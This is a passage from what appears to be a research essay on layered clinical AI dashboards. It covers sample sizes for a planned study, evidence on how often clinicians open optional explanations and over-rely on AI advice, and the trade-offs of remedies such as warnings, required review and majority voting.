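Participants should be practising clinicians working on real past cases with known outcomes, in roughly the time they would have in a clinic. Some of the predictions should be wrong, with a clue to the error in the summary for some of those cases and only in the detail for others. The researchers could measure how often clinicians reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones. A test of understanding should cover both the summary and the detail, and participants should complete the task load questionnaire before the test so that a difficult test doesn't affect their ratings.

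The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For two separate groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. The value of $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For a difference of 10 points on the NASA-TLX and a standard deviation of 20,

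$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{10^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 400}{100} \approx 62.7$$

so each group needs about 63 people, or 252 in all. If a quarter of them failed to finish, as nearly happened in the 2024 diabetes study, the researchers would have to recruit 84 per group.

A standard deviation of 20 is somewhat cautious. Scores had standard deviations of 12.5 and 15.5 in the AICare study, 14 and 16 in the study of abnormal test results, and about 19 in *SelfIE*. With a standard deviation of 15, 36 people per group would be enough. The assumed difference of 10 points is more optimistic, since AICare lowered the score by only 6 points even though it added a prediction and new graphics. Detecting a 6-point difference with a standard deviation of 20 would take about 175 people per group.

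Testing whether layering helps more when there is more to hide requires an even larger sample, because it compares two differences, C minus D and A minus B, and each adds its own uncertainty. To detect a 10-point gap between them, the experiment would need about 126 people per group, or 504 in total.

The study would need far fewer participants if each clinician used both layouts. If a person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people could be enough to compare C and D. But clinicians who started with the full screen would already know what was behind the summary when they saw the layered version, and might open less of it than a new user would. The researchers could vary the order and check whether the result was the same among people who saw the layered version first, though each half of the sample would then have only 16 people.

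A sample sized to detect a difference in task load may also be too small to show that layering is safe. If half the clinicians in each group of 63 notice a particular wrong prediction, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 17 percentage points. The layered dashboard could therefore cause one clinician in six to miss the error without the experiment detecting the effect. Showing each clinician several wrong predictions would narrow the margin. Researchers should also decide before they start how large a drop in error detection they would accept in return for a lower workload score.

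## What clinicians may miss when the details stay closed

A layered dashboard could lower task load but make clinicians worse at spotting the model's mistakes. The argument is that a summary makes the dashboard easier to use, people who put in less effort check the prediction less, and people who check less are more likely to follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance.

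The effect of layering on task load is uncertain because nobody has isolated it. But some evidence suggests that the effort of reading explanations can be useful. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians judged cases to be more difficult when they had AI treatment recommendations and explanations. The paper suggests that the explanations prompted them to consider more factors, especially when the advice went against their own judgment. If so, a summary that makes a case feel easier may do so partly by leading clinicians to consider fewer factors.

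The other two steps depend on what clinicians would do with the details. Hiding the details does little harm if clinicians would also ignore them on a crowded screen, or if reading them would not reveal the mistake.

### How often clinicians open optional details

The best figures on optional AI explanations come from pathology. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, asked 32 pathology professionals to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. An AI system drew a box around each cell it suspected, and right-clicking on a box opened a card with a heat map, confidence figures, likely subtypes and similar examples. Three people hardly used the AI. The other 29 opened the card for an average of 14.5% of its suggestions and kept it open for about four seconds. Fourteen never opened a card, and only four opened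 more than half.

The participants did sometimes follow bad advice. They had examined the same images without AI at least three months earlier, and when their first answer was right but the AI system was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in about 27% of cases on average. That doesn't show that opening more cards would have helped them. Nor is 14.5% necessarily too low, because it would be enough if it included every wrong suggestion.

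In *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, a trial of software for general practitioners, doctors opened even less, clicking on 188 of 3,848 notifications (5%) to read the advice. Use was highest in the first month and fell steadily over the next eight. Some doctors clicked on nearly every notification and others on none. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice*, a review, describes a quality-improvement dashboard that 28% of clinicians used at least once in nine months. Neither tool offered AI explanations, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often clinicians would open them. Designers should still expect many users to see only the summary, especially if they resemble the junior clinicians in Zhu and colleagues' recordings, who explored less than their seniors.

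Some clinicians have a sensible reason to leave the details closed. A physician interviewed for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* saw a deterioration score as one more piece of data that might prompt a second look at the patient. A clinician who uses a score this way has less need to know how the model produced it.

Defenders of layering can reply that people don't make good use of a screen that shows everything at once either. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward. The physicians chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations on one screen. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

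Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 19 participants. Physicians rated the explanations as useful, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports that unsafe advice drew more attention, while attention to explanations did not differ. Physicians in that simulation stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one.

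The reply is therefore only partly right. The physicians in Nagendran and colleagues' study looked at every explanation several times more than they would have by chance, so they did read the explanations. But there is no clear sign that they turned to them when the advice was dangerous.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI system against the benefit of a right answer, and accept its advice when checking isn't worth it. Earlier experiments had usually found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task unaided.

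In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance because following them was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

A simple inequality applies the idea to a dashboard. A nurse opens the details when

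$$q \times d \times B > C$$

Here $q$ is how likely she thinks it is that the model is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the details would reveal the mistake, $B$ is how much time she would give up to catch a mistake, and $C$ is the time checking takes. Suppose $B$ is 400 seconds. The other numbers are invented too, but the reading times match the earlier example, in which the details took 24 seconds when they were behind a click and the full screen took 17 seconds longer to read than the summary.

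| Where the details are | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the details reveal it | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same screen | 10% | 50% | 20 s | 17 s | Yes |
| Behind a click | 10% | 50% | 20 s | 24 s | No |
| Behind a click, with odd values marked | 10% | 80% | 32 s | 15 s | Yes |
| The same, with a more reliable model | 2% | 80% | 6.4 s | 15 s | No |

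An extra click therefore does harm when checking was barely worth the effort without it. A detail view that makes mistakes easy to see can more than make up for the click. The last row is more troubling for designers, because clinicians have less reason to look for the model's remaining mistakes as it improves.

Before opening the details, a nurse has to guess how much effort they will take and how much they will help, so one confusing chart may discourage her from opening others. People can check a maze solution by tracing the path, but a nurse can seldom confirm a diabetes prediction from a chart of SHAP values, so $d$ may be much lower on a real dashboard than in the maze experiments.

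A later experiment supports the prediction about easier checking. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people each reviewed ten of a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw the solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and located any error.

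| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | about 60 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 |

People found more errors in slightly less time with the interactive formats, which had colour coding, a short summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution. Any of these features could explain the improvement. Participants' only task was to check solutions, and nine-tenths of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. A clinician who expects the model to be right has much less reason to check. The experiment shows that a well-designed detail view helps people who are already checking, but not that it makes people more likely to check.

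### Explanations that make over-reliance worse

A large study of skin disease gives reason to doubt that open details protect people from wrong advice, which is the assumption behind the objection to layering. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

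The members of the public each judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without AI. The AI system was right about ten images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three groups also got an explanation, which was a heat map, a set of similar images or a text written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy from unaided judgment, in percentage points.

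| Explanation | When the AI system was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text had the largest effect on accuracy, both when the AI system was right and when it was wrong. When the system was wrong, people who read the text lost significantly more accuracy than people who saw no explanation (p = .035). The texts often cited features that were only partly visible in the image, which sounded convincing to someone without medical training. Hiding the text would have prevented some mistakes but lowered overall accuracy, because the system was right far more often than it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same size, the text would raise average accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 58% of the time.

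The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in each image from a list of 445. They were right 11.5% of the time unaided, and AI advice added 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the text least (17.7), although the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI system against it.

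That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because physicians who start at 11.5% accuracy have little to lose. A physician who followed bad advice by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI system's wrong one would also leave the figure unchanged.

Xu and colleagues also had half the participants make their own decision before seeing the AI system's. The other half saw the AI system's decision first, as they would on a dashboard that opens with a prediction. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians who read the text, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI system went first. Physicians were classed as deferential if they got none of the wrongly predicted cases right. With an accuracy of 11.5% and two or three such cases each, roughly three-quarters of physicians would meet that definition even if they ignored the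 AI system. The result justifies testing the order on dashboards but is weak evidence for choosing one.

Explanations can also help doctors catch errors. Spitzer (2026) reports a study in which physicians did 7.2% better when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only an answer (p = .040), and 9.7% better than when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. How much a clinician loses when a panel stays closed therefore depends on what is in it. Springer and Whittaker's word-by-word colours exposed errors that their gauge hid, but a fluent paragraph defending a wrong diagnosis can hide the error.

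### Conflicting explanations and growing familiarity

A drill-down view may contain explanations that disagree with one another or with the summary. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about this, using the cases of two patients whose deterioration an AI system had correctly predicted. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed three main factors. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. In the other case, both methods listed the sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

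The disagreement did not worry most interviewees, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and a nurse who is already going to the bedside doesn't need two charts to agree. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. But one senior doctor said information out of context could be "sufficient to make me less certain".

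Both alerts in the exercise were correct, which limits what the answers show. A clinician at work doesn't know whether an alert is accurate, and a disagreement between explanations could be one of the few clues that it isn't. A diabetes score is also harder to check at the bedside than a falling blood pressure.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians gain experience and come to trust its predictions. The inequality implies the same, since each correct alert lowers a clinician's estimate of how often the model is wrong. But nobody observed the need for explanations fading. The interviews lasted an hour at most, and the 11 people with experience of computerised decision support had used tools without AI. If the need does fade, staff could stop looking at the details just before a new laboratory method or a change in the patient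 population made the model worse. A warning about the problem would then have to appear on the summary view, where they still look.

### One default for everyone

Clinicians may differ too much for any single starting view to suit them all. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimate, and finally 65 with the estimate and an explanation comparing parts of the image with examples from the training data.

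The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant, and it averaged over some clinicians who did better with explanations and others who did worse. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who afterwards rated the explanations as more helpful tended to have improved more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Nine of the ten were sonographers, so a default based on job title would have given nearly all of them the same screen.

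Ten people are too few to rule out a useful predictor, but a larger study shows a similar spread. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Some changes must be luck, since anyone's score varies from one set of images to the next. It would be practical to let clinicians try both views and choose one, then check their choices against their results.

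### What the summary has to show

If many clinicians read only the summary, it has to include what they need to decide when to open the details. An item belongs in the summary if, without it, a clinician would have no reason to open the details in a case where she needed them. Four kinds of information meet that test.

- **Uncertainty.** A prediction near the border between two risk levels deserves a second look. Six of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees asked for some indication of how certain the system was.
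- **Missing or unusual inputs.** A model can be confident about a prediction that rests on a faulty reading, so a certainty figure will not reveal the problem. One of the interfaces in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) picks out the features of a case that are most unusual compared with similar patients.
- **Poor fit to the patient.** The diabetes model trained only on women can give a man a confident score from perfectly good readings, so neither of the first two signs would warn his nurse.
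- **Conflict between levels.** If the summary names glucose as the main factor and a chart in the drill-down view names insulin, only someone who opens the chart will find out. Software can compare the two and mark the disagreement on the first screen.

These warnings work by changing the nurse's estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 100 patients, and the dashboard marks 20 patients, including 6 of those 10. The chance of a mistake is 30% for a marked patient and 5% for an unmarked one. With the earlier figures, checking is worth 60 seconds for a marked patient and 10 for an unmarked one, and it takes 24. She therefore opens the details only for the 20 marked patients and misses the other four mistakes. If the software marked 80 patients instead, she would learn very little from the marks.

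Regulators leave room for this design. A details button may satisfy the US exemption's condition that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but Gu and colleagues' figures show how large the gap can be between being able to review an explanation and actually reviewing it. The EU AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, calls for designs that let the people overseeing a system understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. It does not prescribe a screen layout, but a first screen with no sign of uncertainty or poor fit would serve those aims badly.

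### Remedies and what they cost

Designers could open the details automatically when a warning appears, or require clinicians to read them every time. The table compares these rules for the same 100 invented patients, using the earlier reading times and assuming that a nurse who reads the details notices half the mistakes.

| Design | Seconds per patient | Mistakes caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
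| Summary only | 8.0 | 0 |
| Details open when there is a warning | 12.8 | 3 |
| Details required for every patient | 32.0 | 5 |
| One screen, read in full | 25.0 | 5 |
| One screen, top panel only | 12.0 | 0 |

Required review catches two more mistakes than automatic opening, but takes 16 extra minutes for each one. The nurse thought catching a mistake was worth less than seven minutes, so she would probably resent the rule and click through without reading. A hospital that counts the harm to patients might think it worth far more time. But if everyone has to read the details every time, a single screen does the same job faster.

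Opening details automatically adds reading time and can also confuse clinicians. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, seven of ten participants were confused or misled when a cancer relapse score appeared with examples of other patients. Opening only the item behind the warning, such as the missing insulin reading, would be less likely to confuse clinicians than opening the whole drill-down view.

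A stricter version withholds the prediction when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this led them to miss patients' conditions more often. One possible reason is that people take a missing prediction as reassurance, and they could take a missing warning mark the same way.

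Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to record their own judgment first, which would address the problem of order but add a step for every patient, including all those for whom the model is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing people to think first made them accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones. People did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so this remedy would probably get low satisfaction ratings even where it worked. Eight of the 29 participants in Gu and colleagues' study did something similar without being told to, keeping the AI system's boxes off most of the time and turning them on briefly for each image. Providing such a switch takes almost no work, but it helps only those who choose to use it.

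Role-based defaults add little work for the user and make sense when jobs differ clearly, such as those of a nurse in a consultation and a researcher repairing data. They don't account for differences within a profession, like those among the sonographers.

The most effective remedy in these studies was also the most labor-intensive. Gu and colleagues combined the separate AI-assisted decisions of three pathologists by majority vote. The share of correct initial judgments that stayed correct after wrong AI advice rose from 73.5% with one pathologist to 96.4% with three. The method requires three people to read every image, so it suits a difficult cancer diagnosis better than a routine diabetes check.

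None of the quicker remedies would show how many mistakes the warnings miss. To find out, a hospital could require a full review of one in every 20 unmarked patients. In the invented example, that adds about one second per patient on average. Collecting enough data would also be slow, since a thousand patients would yield 40 reviews and probably only one newly discovered mistake.
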